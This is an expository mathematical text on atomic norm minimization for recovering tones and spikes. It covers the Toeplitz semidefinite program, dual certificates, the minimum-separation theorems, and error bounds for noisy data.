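Tang and colleagues turned the atomic norm for tones into a finite computation. They left out the factor 1/√n in the tone atom a(f). This omission divides every atomic norm by √n and changes nothing else. The computation starts from the matrix a(f)a(f)*, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Its entry in row j and column k is e^{i2πf(j−k)}, which depends only on j − k, so the matrix is constant along each diagonal. Such a matrix is called a *Toeplitz matrix*, and Toep(u) is the one that has u as its first column and equals its own conjugate transpose.

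The program has the unknowns u and t:

minimize trace(Toep(u))/(2n) + t/2

subject to M = [ Toep(u), x ; x*, t ] having no negative eigenvalue.

M is Toep(u) with x added as an extra column, x* as an extra row and the number t in the corner. Having no negative eigenvalue means v*Mv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The claim is that the minimum equals ‖x‖_A.

*The minimum is at most the atomic norm.* Take any decomposition x = Σ c_k e^{iφ_k} a(f_k) with c_k > 0. Set Toep(u) = Σ c_k a(f_k)a(f_k)* and t = Σ c_k. Then M is the sum of the matrices c_k b_k b_k*, where b_k is the vector e^{iφ_k}a(f_k) with a 1 appended. M therefore has no negative eigenvalue, so u and t satisfy the constraint. Each a(f_k)a(f_k)* has n ones on its diagonal, so the trace of Toep(u) is n Σ c_k and the objective equals Σ c_k.

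*The minimum is at least the atomic norm.* Take any u and t that satisfy the constraint. Toep(u) then has no negative eigenvalue either, and a classical theorem of Carathéodory provides frequencies f_k and positive numbers d_k with

Toep(u) = Σ d_k a(f_k)a(f_k)*,

where the number of terms is the rank of the matrix. This is the *Vandermonde decomposition*. The constraint on M also forces x to be a combination of the same atoms, x = Σ w_k a(f_k). These atoms are linearly independent, so some vector q satisfies ⟨q, a(f_k)⟩ = w_k/|w_k| for every k with w_k ≠ 0, and ⟨q, a(f_k)⟩ = 1 for the others. Now test M on the vector v that consists of q followed by −1:

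v*Mv = Σ d_k − 2 Σ |w_k| + t ≥ 0.

Since the trace of Toep(u) is n Σ d_k, the objective equals (Σ d_k + t)/2. It is therefore at least Σ |w_k|, which is at least ‖x‖_A. (The original proof reaches the same bound through a Schur complement and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.)

Only Carathéodory's theorem is specific to tones. *Vandermonde Decomposition of Multilevel Toeplitz Matrices With Application to Multidimensional Super-Resolution* (Yang, Xie and Stoica, 2015) traces it to 1911 work by Carathéodory and Fejér. Pisarenko rediscovered the theorem in the 1970s, and it underlies MUSIC and related methods. In those methods, the Toeplitz matrix is the covariance of many snapshots with uncorrelated sources, whereas the semidefinite program constructs a matrix of the same form from a single snapshot.

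Tang and colleagues also show that minimizing the rank of Toep(u) under the same constraint gives the smallest number of tones that reproduce x. The atomic norm replaces this rank with a trace, much as the ℓ1 norm replaces a count of nonzero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values.

### Reading off the frequencies

The goal is usually to find the frequencies rather than the value of the norm, and they can be recovered from the program's solution in two ways.

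One is the Toeplitz matrix. If its rank r is below n, Yang and colleagues note, its Vandermonde decomposition is unique, and finding the roots of a polynomial or solving an eigenvalue problem yields the r frequencies. At full rank the decomposition is never unique. For any frequency f, subtracting the largest multiple of a(f)a(f)* that leaves no negative eigenvalue gives a matrix of rank n − 1. That matrix has its own decomposition, and adding back the subtracted term gives a decomposition of the original matrix that includes f. Since f can be any frequency and each decomposition contains only n of them, there are infinitely many decompositions.

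The other place is the dual polynomial Q(f) = Σ q_k e^{−i2πkf}. The dual problem maximizes Re⟨q, x⟩ subject to |Q(f)| ≤ 1 for all f. That is one constraint for every frequency, but it too has a finite form. It holds exactly when there is an n × n matrix H such that

- [ H, q ; q*, 1 ] has no negative eigenvalue, and
- the main diagonal of H sums to 1 and each of its other diagonals sums to 0.

The diagonal sums imply a(f)*H a(f) = 1 at every frequency, and the matrix condition implies |Q(f)|² ≤ a(f)*H a(f), so |Q(f)| ≤ 1. The converse, that a suitable H exists for every Q satisfying this bound, relies on the theorem that every nonnegative trigonometric polynomial in one variable is the squared magnitude of another polynomial.

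Solvers usually return q along with u and t. The user then evaluates |Q| on a fine grid of frequencies, finds the points where it reaches 1, and solves a linear system for the weights. Unlike Prony's method and MUSIC, neither route requires the number of tones in advance. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa count this as a main difference from the older methods. In practice, the user still has to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero, or how close to 1 a peak must be.

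The optimal q need not be unique either. Whenever the true decomposition is optimal, |Q| reaches one at every true frequency, but for some optimal q it may also reach one at false frequencies. Tang and colleagues prove that if at least one optimal q has no false peaks, interior-point solvers, the standard type for small semidefinite programs, converge to an optimal q without false peaks.

### Two samples, then three

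With n = 2 everything can be worked out by hand. An atom with its phase is a pair of complex numbers of magnitude one, (e^{iφ}, e^{i(φ+2πf)}), and every such pair is an atom. Averages of points on the unit circle fill the disc, and the two entries vary independently, so the hull consists of all pairs whose entries have magnitude at most one. Hence

‖x‖_A = max(|x_0|, |x_1|), and ‖q‖*_A = |q_0| + |q_1|.

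Take x = (1, 0), which has norm 1. For every frequency f,

(1, 0) = ½ a(f) + ½ a(f + ½),

because the second entries cancel. Each of these decompositions has total weight 1, so there are infinitely many optimal ones. The measure that spreads its weight evenly over all frequencies is optimal too. The semidefinite program has only one solution, t = 1 with the identity as its Toeplitz matrix, but the identity has full rank and therefore infinitely many Vandermonde decompositions. The dual polynomial is no help. The only optimal q is (1, 0), so Q(f) = 1 at every frequency. Solving the program thus yields the correct norm without identifying any atoms.

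This is hardly the program's fault, since no single tone gives (1, 0) and two samples cannot determine two tones. A third sample shows what the norm can do. The sum of the tones with frequencies 0 and ½ is

x = (1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 2).

Three samples are still too few to determine two tones by counting unknowns, and Prony's equations have infinitely many solutions. The frequencies 1/6 and 1/3 also reproduce x, but with complex weights of magnitude 2, so their magnitudes total 4, compared with 2 for the original pair. The vector q = (½, 0, ½) shows that 2 is the minimum, because Re⟨q, x⟩ = 2 and |Q(f)| = |cos 2πf| never exceeds one. Since |Q(f)| equals one only at 0 and ½, the original decomposition is the only optimal one. The Toeplitz matrix has first column (2, 0, 2) and rank 2. It maps the vector (1, 0, −1) to zero, and the roots of the corresponding equation, z² = 1, give the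 same two frequencies.

### Recovery from random samples

The program can also fill in missing samples. Suppose we observe x_j only for j in a set of m of the n positions. We treat the other entries of x as additional unknowns and minimize the atomic norm over all possible completions of the signal. Prony's recurrence cannot do this directly, because it requires consecutive samples.

The main theorem of Tang and colleagues gives conditions under which the completed signal is the true one. Let

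x_j = Σ c_k e^{i2πf_k j}, for j = 0, …, n − 1,

be a sum of s tones without noise, and assume the following:

- The m observed positions are a uniformly random subset of the n positions.
- The signs c_k/|c_k| are independent and uniformly distributed on the complex unit circle.
- Any two frequencies are at least 1/⌊(n−1)/4⌋ apart, measured around the circle on which 0 and 1 coincide. This is roughly 4/n.
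- m ≥ C max { log²(n/δ), s log(s/δ) log(n/δ) }, where C is a fixed but unspecified constant.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the semidefinite program recovers all n samples and locates the frequencies exactly.

Separation matters because two close tones with opposite signs nearly cancel, and other atoms can then reproduce the small remainder with less total weight. The required separation depends on n, not m. For 40 consecutive samples, the corresponding theorem for complete data would require a separation of about 4/40 = 0.1, while 40 samples scattered over 256 positions require only about 4/256, or 0.016. Tang and colleagues believe that only their method of proof needs the random signs.

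The proof constructs a dual certificate, a polynomial whose coefficients must be zero at every unobserved position. This rules out the construction that Emmanuel Candès and Carlos Fernandez-Granda had used for complete data. Tang and colleagues instead build a polynomial from the observed positions alone and show that it is probably close to the complete-data certificate on a finite grid of frequencies, which is used only in the proof. They then extend the result to the frequencies between grid points with a bound on how fast polynomials can change.

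The theorem is of little use for deciding how many samples to take from a short record. With six tones, 256 positions and δ = 0.01, the expression that C multiplies is about 390, which exceeds the 256 samples available. In a test of that size, the program located all six frequencies accurately from 40 samples.

The larger comparison was with ℓ1 minimization on grids 4, 16 and 64 times as dense as the natural one. It covered signals of 64, 128 and 256 samples, with one tone for every 16, 32 or 64 samples and 5, 10 or 20 observations per tone. The frequencies were random or equally spaced, the magnitudes equal or varying, and the signs real or complex. Ten repetitions of each setting gave 1,920 usable runs.

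| Method | Median error | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 34 s |
| ℓ1, spacing 1/(4n) | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 12 s |
| ℓ1, spacing 1/(16n) | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 s |
| ℓ1, spacing 1/(64n) | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 70 s |

Each fourfold refinement of the grid divided the error by about 16, so the error fell with the square of the spacing. If this trend continued, ℓ1 minimization would need a grid about 12,000 times as dense as the natural one to match the semidefinite program's error. The semidefinite program was already twice as fast as ℓ1 minimization on the densest grid tested.

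These runs contained no noise, which removes most of the accuracy advantage. If the samples are wrong by one per cent, an answer correct to nine digits is no more useful than one correct to four. The signals were also short, and the timings do not apply to long records because general interior-point solvers typically handle only a few hundred variables, according to Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

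A further experiment varied the number of tones s and the number of observations m for n = 128, and counted a run as successful if the relative error was at most 10⁻⁶. With frequencies at least 1.5/n apart, the boundary between success and failure was sharp and lay close to the line s = m/2, where the number of unknowns equals the number of observations. With a minimum distance of 1/n the boundary was blurred, and the unexpected failures had pairs of frequencies only slightly more than 1/n apart. This suggests that the theorem's distance of 4/n is several times larger than necessary for typical signals.

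### Two or more frequencies per atom

In many applications an atom has more than one frequency. For example, a flat array of sensors measures two angles for each source, and the atom for the pair (f, g) has the entry e^{i2π(fj + gk)} at position (j, k) in the array. The atomic norm is defined as before, and a(f, g)a(f, g)* is now a block Toeplitz matrix whose blocks are also Toeplitz. One can replace Toep(u) with a matrix of this form and solve the resulting program.

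The first half of the proof still works, so the program's minimum is a lower bound on the atomic norm. The second half fails because a matrix with this block structure and no negative eigenvalue need not be a positive combination of atoms, so the bound is not always exact. In a 2015 paper, Yang and colleagues show that such a combination exists and is unique when the matrix's rank is smaller than the number of samples along every axis. If the solution meets this condition, the minimum equals the atomic norm. For a 12 × 12 array, the condition allows at most 11 sources, although the matrix has 144 rows.

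In *Precise Semidefinite Programming Formulation of Atomic Norm Minimization*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2013) work with the dual problem instead. The constraint is now |Q(f, g)| ≤ 1 for a polynomial in two variables. In one variable, every nonnegative trigonometric polynomial is a single squared magnitude, but this theorem does not extend to two. A strictly positive polynomial is still a sum of squares, but the squares may have a higher degree than the polynomial, and nobody knows in advance how high.

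Their procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a degree for each variable, at least as high as that of Q, and pad q with zeros to match.
2. Solve the dual program with a correspondingly larger matrix H. Every q it allows satisfies |Q| ≤ 1, so its maximum is a lower bound on the atomic norm.
3. Find the frequency pairs where |Q| reaches one, and fit the weights to the observations. The sum of their magnitudes is an upper bound.
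4. If the two bounds agree, the solution is exact. Otherwise raise the degrees and repeat.

In their test, a 12 × 12 signal contained eight frequency pairs, and 60 of the 144 samples were available. The lowest possible degrees, which give a matrix H with 144 rows, were enough. Doubling the number of rows per axis would have given H 576 rows. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa report that the lowest level usually suffices in practice. The word "precise" in the title is slightly too strong, however. Yang and colleagues point out that the program at any fixed degree is strictly speaking a relaxation, and the test in step 4 can confirm that an answer is exact only after the program has been solved.

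### Other curves of atoms

The atomic norm and its dual are as easy to define for an arbitrary family a(θ) as for tones, but they may be impossible to compute exactly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that the convex hull of an arbitrary set of atoms may have no computable description. If each atom is a Gaussian bump centred at θ, for example, the dual constraint bounds a weighted sum of Gaussians at every θ. This sum is not a polynomial of fixed degree, so no finite matrix H of the kind above is equivalent to the constraint. On the primal side, the matrices a(θ)a(θ)* are not Toeplitz, and Carathéodory's theorem has no counterpart.

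Some families do allow a similar treatment. If the frequencies of a sum of tones lie in known bands, the atoms occupy only a few arcs of the original curve. *Super-resolution Line Spectrum Estimation with Block Priors* (Mishra, Cho and colleagues, 2014) derives an exact program for this case, using the fact that a polynomial that is nonnegative on an interval can also be written in terms of squares. The program needs two matrices for each band instead of one for the whole range.

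If the atoms are the solutions of polynomial equations, sums of squares give a sequence of approximations to the atomic norm. Each one replaces the convex hull of the atoms with a larger set, so it underestimates the norm. Tighter approximations need larger matrices, but looser ones can require more measurements. For example, the number of Gaussian measurements needed to recover a rank-one m × m matrix with entries ±1 is proportional to m with either the exact norm or a standard semidefinite approximation. It rises to about m²/4 with a much cruder approximation.

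An exact program also exists for any closed curve whose coordinates are finite sums of sines and cosines of θ. Such a curve is a(θ) = B e(θ), where e(θ) is a tone atom with entries from e^{−i2πKθ} to e^{i2πKθ} and B is a fixed matrix. B maps the hull of the tones onto the hull of the curve, so the atomic norm of x is the smallest tone norm of any z with Bz = x. The Toeplitz program computes this norm if z replaces x in the matrix M and Bz = x is added as a constraint. Recovery from missing samples is the special case in which B keeps the observed entries and deletes the rest. A circle needs only K = 1, and a curve of this form with moderate K closely approximates a smooth closed curve. The program requires B as an input, so it applies only to curves whose shape is already known.

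## From 2012: how far apart atoms must be

The semidefinite program finds a decomposition with the smallest total weight. That decomposition is the true one only if no other combination of atoms reproduces the signal with as little weight, which depends on how far apart the true atoms are and on the signs of their weights.

### The theorem for complete data

Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, describe the problem in terms of imaging. Spikes with complex weights c_j sit at positions t_j between 0 and 1, and an instrument that blurs fine detail passes only the Fourier coefficients

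y_k = Σ c_j e^{−i2πk t_j}, for k = −f_c, …, f_c.

The *cutoff frequency* f_c is the highest frequency measured, and there are n = 2f_c + 1 coefficients. This is the same as the tone problem, with t_j as the frequency and k as the sample number. Numbering the samples from the middle instead of from the start changes the phases of the weights but not their magnitudes. The *minimum separation* Δ is the smallest distance between two spikes, again measured around the circle.

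The theorem has two conditions:

- Δ ≥ 2/f_c, and
- f_c ≥ 128.

Under these conditions, the true measure has a smaller total variation norm than any other measure that reproduces the data. If the weights are known to be real, a separation of 1.87/f_c is enough.

For f_c = 128, there are 257 coefficients and the separation is 1/64, about four times the natural grid spacing of 1/n. At most 64 spikes fit around the circle at that distance, half of the 128 spikes that 257 coefficients can determine.

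Unlike the theorem for randomly chosen samples, this one involves no probability and covers every choice of phases. It also holds for weights of any size, so the minimization finds a faint spike even when the side lobes of a bright one hide it in the blurred data.

Conditions based on coherence give much weaker guarantees than the separation theorem. Candès and Fernandez-Granda consider 1,000 coefficients and a grid of 20,000 positions. A refined coherence condition, which adds up the correlations between atoms, guarantees recovery of at most three spikes, while the separation theorem allows 250. Kahane's earlier guarantee for spikes on a grid also required a minimum distance between them, but that distance grew without limit as the grid became finer.

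Solving the semidefinite program recovers the positions almost exactly in practice, though no numerical test can confirm that they are exact. In one test, Candès and Fernandez-Granda took f_c = 100 and generated 100 signals, each with about 25 spikes at random positions at least 2/f_c apart. The average position error was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the largest was 2 × 10⁻⁸.

### Building the certificate

The proof constructs a dual certificate for every possible choice of phases. Here the certificate is a trigonometric polynomial

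q(t) = Σ q_k e^{i2πkt}, with k from −f_c to f_c,

that equals c_j/|c_j| at each spike and has magnitude below one everywhere else. A natural first attempt is to put a copy of the correlation kernel at each spike and multiply it by the required phase. But the side lobes of that kernel decay only as one over the distance, so the contributions of many distant spikes can add up to a large number.

Candès and Fernandez-Granda therefore use a kernel that decays as the fourth power of the distance:

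K(t) = [ sin((f_c/2 + 1)πt) / ((f_c/2 + 1) sin πt) ]⁴.

For even f_c, this is a trigonometric polynomial with no frequency above f_c. The fast decay comes with a wide central peak, which first reaches zero at 2/(f_c + 2). Spikes at least 2/f_c apart therefore lie outside each other's central peaks, and outside the central peak K never exceeds about 0.002 for large f_c.

Copies of K alone are not quite enough. The neighbours' contributions slope slightly at each spike, so the magnitude of the sum would exceed one just beside it. To remove the slope, the proof adds copies of the derivative K′:

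q(t) = Σ α_j K(t − t_j) + Σ β_j K′(t − t_j).

The coefficients must satisfy q(t_j) = c_j/|c_j| and q′(t_j) = 0 at every spike. For s spikes, these are 2s linear equations in 2s unknowns.

Solving these equations is the first step that requires separation. In the equations for the slope, a spike's own kernel contributes a coefficient of about 3.29 f_c², while the coefficients from all the other spikes add up to at most 1.05 f_c². The equations are therefore close enough to independent to have a unique solution, in which each α_j differs from the required phase by less than one per cent and each β_j is at most 0.033/f_c.

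It remains to show that |q| stays below one between the spikes. The proof divides the distance to the nearest spike into four ranges.

| Distance from the nearest spike, in units of 1/f_c | Why the magnitude of q is below one |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.165 | It has its peak at the spike and curves downwards |
| 0.165 to 0.427 | It is at most 0.9999 |
| 0.427 to 0.756 | It is at most 0.9997 |
| More than 0.756 | It is at most 0.758 |

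These bounds also depend on the separation, because each includes the largest possible contribution from all the other spikes. Two of the bounds barely meet what the proof requires, so this version of the proof would not work at a much smaller separation. Recovery could still work there, because the bounds assume that all contributions add up in the worst way, and another kernel might give better bounds. The condition f_c ≥ 128 is also technical, and the proof uses it to bound the kernel far from its peak.

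### Why opposite signs need room

Suppose two neighbouring spikes have weights 1 and −1. A certificate must then fall from 1 to −1 between them. Bernstein's inequality limits how fast it can do so: a trigonometric polynomial with no frequency above f_c and magnitude at most one has a derivative of at most 2πf_c. To change by 2, it needs a distance of at least

2/(2πf_c) = 1/(πf_c).

Opposite spikes closer than this have no certificate, so minimizing the total weight cannot recover them.

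This estimate is too low because it assumes the polynomial falls at its maximum slope the whole way, but a certificate must be flat at both spikes. The function that falls fastest from a maximum of 1 to −1 is cos(2πf_c t), which takes a distance of 1/(2f_c), so the limit rises to 1/(2f_c).

A small case shows what the minimization returns instead. Let f_c = 2, with a weight of 1 at position 1/24 and a weight of −1 at −1/24. The spikes are 1/12 apart, a third of the limit of 1/4. Their five coefficients are y_k = −2i sin(πk/12), and the following four spikes have exactly the same coefficients:

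| Position | −3/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.067 | −0.433 | 0.433 | −0.067 |

The magnitudes of these weights sum to 1, compared with 2 for the true pair. The polynomial sin(4πt) is a certificate for the four spikes because it equals the sign of the weight at each spike and lies strictly between −1 and 1 elsewhere. The minimization therefore returns the four spikes. The closest of them are 1/12 from a true position, which is also the distance between the two true spikes.

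### From 2 to 1.26, and the converse

Candès and Fernandez-Granda mention a longer, unpublished proof that lowers the constant from 2 to 1.85. Fernandez-Granda (2015) made a larger improvement in *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming*, proving exact recovery for Δ ≥ 1.26/f_c when f_c ≥ 1,000. At f_c = 1,000 this allows 793 spikes around the circle, compared with 500 for the constant 2.

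The proof has the same structure but uses a different kernel. The earlier kernel is a fourth power, so it is a product of four identical kernels that each use a quarter of the available bandwidth. Fernandez-Granda instead multiplies three ordinary correlation kernels, with cutoffs of 0.247 f_c, 0.339 f_c and 0.414 f_c. The cutoffs add up to f_c, so the product is still an admissible polynomial. Its tails decay only as the inverse cube of the distance, but its peak is sharper, with a curvature of about 4.6 f_c² instead of 3.3 f_c². A computer evaluates the bounds on a very fine grid, and a further argument covers the points in between. According to Fernandez-Granda, the same construction lowers the separation in the theorem for random samples from about 4/n to about 2.5/n.

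Simulations suggested early on that the true constant is near 1. Candès and Fernandez-Granda searched for difficult signals on a grid of 4,096 points. They added spikes one at a time, at least a chosen distance apart, to make the atoms as nearly dependent as possible, and then chose the weights that made the data smallest. Recovering these signals required a separation of about 1/f_c. Fernandez-Granda found a transition at about the same distance with random positions and signs.

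Ferreira Da Costa and Dai (2018), in *A Tight Converse to the Spectral Resolution Limit via Convex Programming*, proved that the constant cannot be lower than 1. For any δ > 2 and all sufficiently large f_c, they construct a set of spikes with a separation of

1/f_c − δ/f_c²

for which the minimization fails with some choice of phases. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that every choice of phases has a certificate. A suitable average of several certificates is then a polynomial P that equals 1 at one chosen spike and 0 at all the others, and never exceeds one in magnitude.
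2. Every certificate is flat at every spike, so P has a double zero at each of the other spikes. Each double zero contributes a factor sin²(π(t − t_j)), which uses up one of the f_c available frequencies.
3. Place f_c spikes in a row at the stated spacing. The double zeros use f_c − 1 frequencies, and only one factor of the form (1 − γ) + γ cos 2πt remains free.
4. The row does not quite close the circle. It leaves a gap of about (1 + δ)/f_c opposite the chosen spike, and there the product of the sin² factors is at least of order f_c^{2(δ−1)}.
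5. The free factor can reduce this by a factor of order f_c² at most. Since δ > 2, P exceeds one in the gap once f_c is large enough, which contradicts step 1.

The failing example is extreme because it packs the circle almost completely and needs unfavourable phases. It is therefore consistent with the experiment by Tang and colleagues in which random frequencies at least 1.5/n apart, or about 0.75/f_c, caused few recovery problems.

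For large f_c, the smallest separation that guarantees recovery for all phases thus lies between 1/f_c and 1.26/f_c. Ferreira Da Costa and Chi's *On the Stable Resolution Limit of Total Variation Regularization for Spike Deconvolution* (2019, revised March 2020) lists the known constants and includes no sufficient separation below Fernandez-Granda's. For signals with only two spikes, it gives a necessary separation of 1/n, which is nearly equal to the 1/(2f_c) from the cosine argument.

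### Positive weights

If all the weights are positive, the certificate must equal 1 at every spike and never has to change sign. One can then write it down directly:

q(t) = 1 − sin²(π(t − t_1)) sin²(π(t − t_2)) ⋯ sin²(π(t − t_s)).

It equals 1 at the s spikes, lies between 0 and 1 everywhere else, and has no frequency above s, so it is admissible whenever s ≤ f_c. This means 2s + 1 coefficients are enough to recover s positive spikes, however close together they are. For f_c = 128, the limit is 128 spikes, twice the number in the separation theorem. Candès and Fernandez-Granda attribute the result for continuous positions to De Castro and Gamboa, after earlier work on finite grids.

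Recovery here relies on the weights being nonnegative, rather than on the minimization. The coefficient y_0 is the sum of the weights, so every nonnegative measure that fits the data has the same total mass. The certificate shows that only one such measure exists.

The pair of spikes at −1/24 and 1/24 from the earlier example becomes recoverable from its five coefficients if both weights are 1. But every certificate with f_c = 2 is within about 0.0006 of 1 midway between the spikes, so it barely distinguishes the true positions from the points between them.

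The exception applies to images of stars or fluorescent molecules, whose brightness is always positive. It usually doesn't apply to a sum of tones, because the weights would be positive only if all the tones were in phase at the middle sample.

The exception also extends beyond Fourier coefficients. Suppose the data are pixel values and each source contributes a blurred spot of known shape, such as a Gaussian. Schiebinger, Robeva and Recht first showed that noiseless recovery of positive sources in one dimension then needs no separation, according to *Multivariate Super-Resolution without Separation* (Kurmanbek and Robeva, 2022). The shifted copies of the blur, one for each pixel, must form a *Tchebychev system*, which means that for m copies and any m distinct positions, the m × m matrix of their values is invertible. A nonzero combination of the m copies then has at most m − 1 zeros, like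 a polynomial of degree m − 1.

This count of zeros determines how many pixels the method needs. The certificate here is a combination of the copies that is zero at the K sources and positive everywhere else. It touches zero at each source without crossing it, so each source counts as two zeros, and 2K zeros require at least 2K + 1 functions.

Kurmanbek and Robeva extend the result to d dimensions for blurs that are products of one-dimensional functions, as a Gaussian is. A grid of (2K + 1)^d pixels is then enough. For ten sources in the plane, this is 441 pixels, many more than the 30 unknown coordinates and intensities. When the data contain noise, the constants in their error bound again depend on the separation.

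### The plane, the sphere and jumps

In two dimensions, the data are the Fourier coefficients with both frequencies between −f_c and f_c. The distance between two sources is the larger of their two coordinate differences, so sources may share one coordinate if they differ enough in the other. Candès and Fernandez-Granda prove exact recovery of real weights when sources are at least 2.38/f_c apart, and state that complex weights need a slightly different constant. They did not seriously try to optimize these values. They also show that in every higher dimension a separation of a constant times 1/f_c is enough, where the constant depends only on the dimension.

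In *Two-Dimensional Super-Resolution via Convex Relaxation*, Valiulahi, Daei and colleagues (2017) lowered the required separation in the plane to 1.68/f_c for complex weights. Their kernel is the product of two copies of Fernandez-Granda's, one for each coordinate, and the certificate also uses the kernel's two partial derivatives to make its slope zero in every direction at each source. The theorem requires f_c ≥ 2,000, or about 16 million coefficients. At f_c = 2,000, a square grid of about 1.4 million sources satisfies the separation condition. In their simulations, which used far fewer samples, recovery went from failing to succeeding at a separation of around 1.4/f_c.

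Bendory, Dekel and Feuer extended the certificate argument to the sphere, using spherical harmonics up to degree N instead of Fourier coefficients. The required distance between spikes is proportional to 1/N. Positive spikes are again an exception, since they need a limit on their number instead of a minimum separation.

The one-dimensional theorem also applies to piecewise constant functions, because their derivatives consist of spikes at the jumps. Multiplying the function's k-th Fourier coefficient by i2πk gives the derivative's k-th coefficient, so minimizing the total variation norm of the derivative locates the jumps exactly if they are at least 2/f_c apart. The k = 0 coefficient is the function's average.

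### A limit of the method and a limit of the data

In the example with f_c = 2, the minimization replaces the opposite pair with four wrong spikes, even though no other set of two or fewer spikes has the same five coefficients. Prony's method finds the pair from any four consecutive coefficients. So without noise, the separation condition reflects a limitation of the convex method rather than a lack of information in the data.

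When there are many spikes, two different signals can produce exactly the same data, so no method can tell them apart. If spikes slightly less than 1/n apart fill the circle, there are more than n of them, and some choice of weights, not all zero, makes all n coefficients zero. Every second spike can then go into one signal and the rest, with their signs reversed, into another. These two signals have the same data but no positions in common, and the spikes within each are almost 2/n apart, or about 1/f_c.

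Clusters that fill only part of the circle cause nearly the same trouble. Candès and Fernandez-Granda took 48 neighbouring positions on a grid with a quarter of the natural spacing. In a 24-dimensional subspace of the 48-dimensional space of weights, a perturbation of relative size 5 × 10⁻⁸ can cancel any signal. For f_c = 1,000, Fernandez-Granda shows two signals whose data are almost indistinguishable, although they have no position in common and each has a separation of 0.9/f_c. Ferreira Da Costa and Dai cite a proof that such pairs exist in general below 1/f_c, and that the difference in their data shrinks exponentially as f_c grows.

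For densely packed spikes with arbitrary phases, the convex method therefore needs little more separation than any method would need in practice. Its disadvantage is larger when there are only a few spikes, as with the opposite pair, and the data may still be good enough for another method when the convex one fails. Güntürk and Li (2022), in *Quantization for spectral super-resolution*, note that some algorithm may still recover very close points, but that small noise can then cause large errors.

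Recording several signals with the same spike positions but different weights can reduce the separation that the convex method needs. Fernandez-Granda minimized a joint norm over such signals, much as ℓ1-SVD does with snapshots on a grid. As the number of signals grew, the separation at which recovery became exact fell from about 1/f_c to about 1/(2f_c). Below that distance, a single signal can be almost invisible in the data.

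## From 2012: recovery from noisy data

Real samples contain noise, so no method can recover the atoms exactly. We can still judge an estimate by how close it comes to the noiseless signal, where it places the atoms and how many it reports. An estimate may do well by one of these measures and badly by the others. In the f_c = 2 example of the previous section, the minimization replaced a pair of opposite spikes with four spikes that have the same five coefficients. This answer matches the signal exactly, but it has twice the right number of spikes, all in the wrong places.

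### Denoising the signal

Suppose we observe y = x + w, where x is a sum of k tones and the entries of w are independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Bhaskar, Tang and Recht (2012), in *Atomic norm denoising with applications to line spectral estimation*, take as their estimate x̂ the vector z that minimizes

½‖y − z‖² + τ‖z‖_A.

This is the Lasso with a continuous dictionary, and for tones it is again a semidefinite program. It needs a rough estimate of the noise level but not the number of tones.

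The penalty τ sets how much of y is treated as noise. Bhaskar and colleagues omit the factor 1/√n from the atoms. With that scaling, if y is a single noiseless tone with weight c > 0, the estimate is the same tone with weight c − τ/n, or zero if c is below τ/n. The method therefore shrinks every weight a little and deletes the faintest tones.

If y is pure noise w, the correct estimate is zero. The program returns zero exactly when the dual norm ‖w‖*_A, the largest correlation of w with any atom, is at most τ. So τ should be at least roughly the expected value of this norm.

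At any one frequency, the correlation is typically about σ√n. Taking the maximum over infinitely many frequencies raises this only to about σ√(n log n), because a polynomial with n coefficients cannot change much over distances far below 1/n. For n = 128, Bhaskar and colleagues bound the expected maximum between 19σ and 41σ. They set τ to the upper bound, which here shrinks each weight by about 0.32σ.

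A short calculation bounds the error. Let r = y − x̂ be the residual. Optimality of x̂ means that ‖r‖*_A ≤ τ and Re⟨r, x̂⟩ = τ‖x̂‖_A. Since x̂ − x = w − r,

‖x̂ − x‖² = Re⟨w − r, x̂ − x⟩ ≤ (‖w‖*_A − τ)‖x̂‖_A + (‖w‖*_A + τ)‖x‖_A.

If τ is at least ‖w‖*_A, the first term is not positive and the squared error is at most 2τ‖x‖_A. For tones this gives a mean squared error per sample of order

σ √(log n / n) · Σ|c_j|.

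The argument does not use the distance between the tones, so it holds even when they are arbitrarily close together. It also holds for any other set of atoms once the dual norm of the noise is known.

Separation improves the rate. Tang, Bhaskar and Recht (2013), in *Near Minimax Line Spectral Estimation*, prove that if the frequencies are more than 4/n apart, the same estimator has an error of order

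σ² k log(n) / n

with high probability. Apart from the logarithm, halving this error takes twice as many samples, whereas halving the earlier bound takes four times as many. They also show that no method can have a worst-case error below a constant times σ² k log(n/4k)/n. Someone who knew the frequencies in advance and fitted only the weights would still have an error of order σ²k/n, so not knowing them costs no more than a logarithmic factor.

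### Locating the atoms

The residual also yields the frequencies, since r/τ serves as the dual certificate and |⟨r, a(f)⟩| reaches τ at every frequency in the estimate. This does not establish how close the estimated frequencies are to the true ones.

Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Super-Resolution from Noisy Data*, answer it at a chosen level of detail. The data stop at the cutoff frequency f_c, and we want a picture as sharp as an instrument with a higher cutoff f_hi would give. The *super-resolution factor* is

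SRF = f_hi / f_c.

To measure the error, they blur both the estimate and the true spikes with a kernel of width about 1/f_hi and integrate the absolute difference. The estimate is the measure of smallest total variation norm among those that match the data to within the noise level δ. If the spikes are at least 2/f_c apart, the error is at most

C · SRF² · δ,

where C is a fixed but unspecified constant.

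If f_c = 100, the super-resolution factor at f_hi = 400 is 4 and the bound is 16Cδ. At f_hi = 800 the bound is 64Cδ, so keeping it at 16Cδ would require a quarter of the noise. If the estimate misplaces a spike of weight 1 by 0.0002, that adds about 0.05 to the error at f_hi = 100 and about 0.19 at f_hi = 400. This contribution grows only in proportion to the super-resolution factor, while the bound grows with its square.

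The square comes from the shape of the dual certificate near a spike. The certificate is flat at the spike and falls below one in proportion to the square of the distance, so at a distance of 1/f_hi the gap is proportional to 1/SRF². Moving weight this far from its spike raises the total very little, so noise of size δ can displace weight of order SRF²δ.

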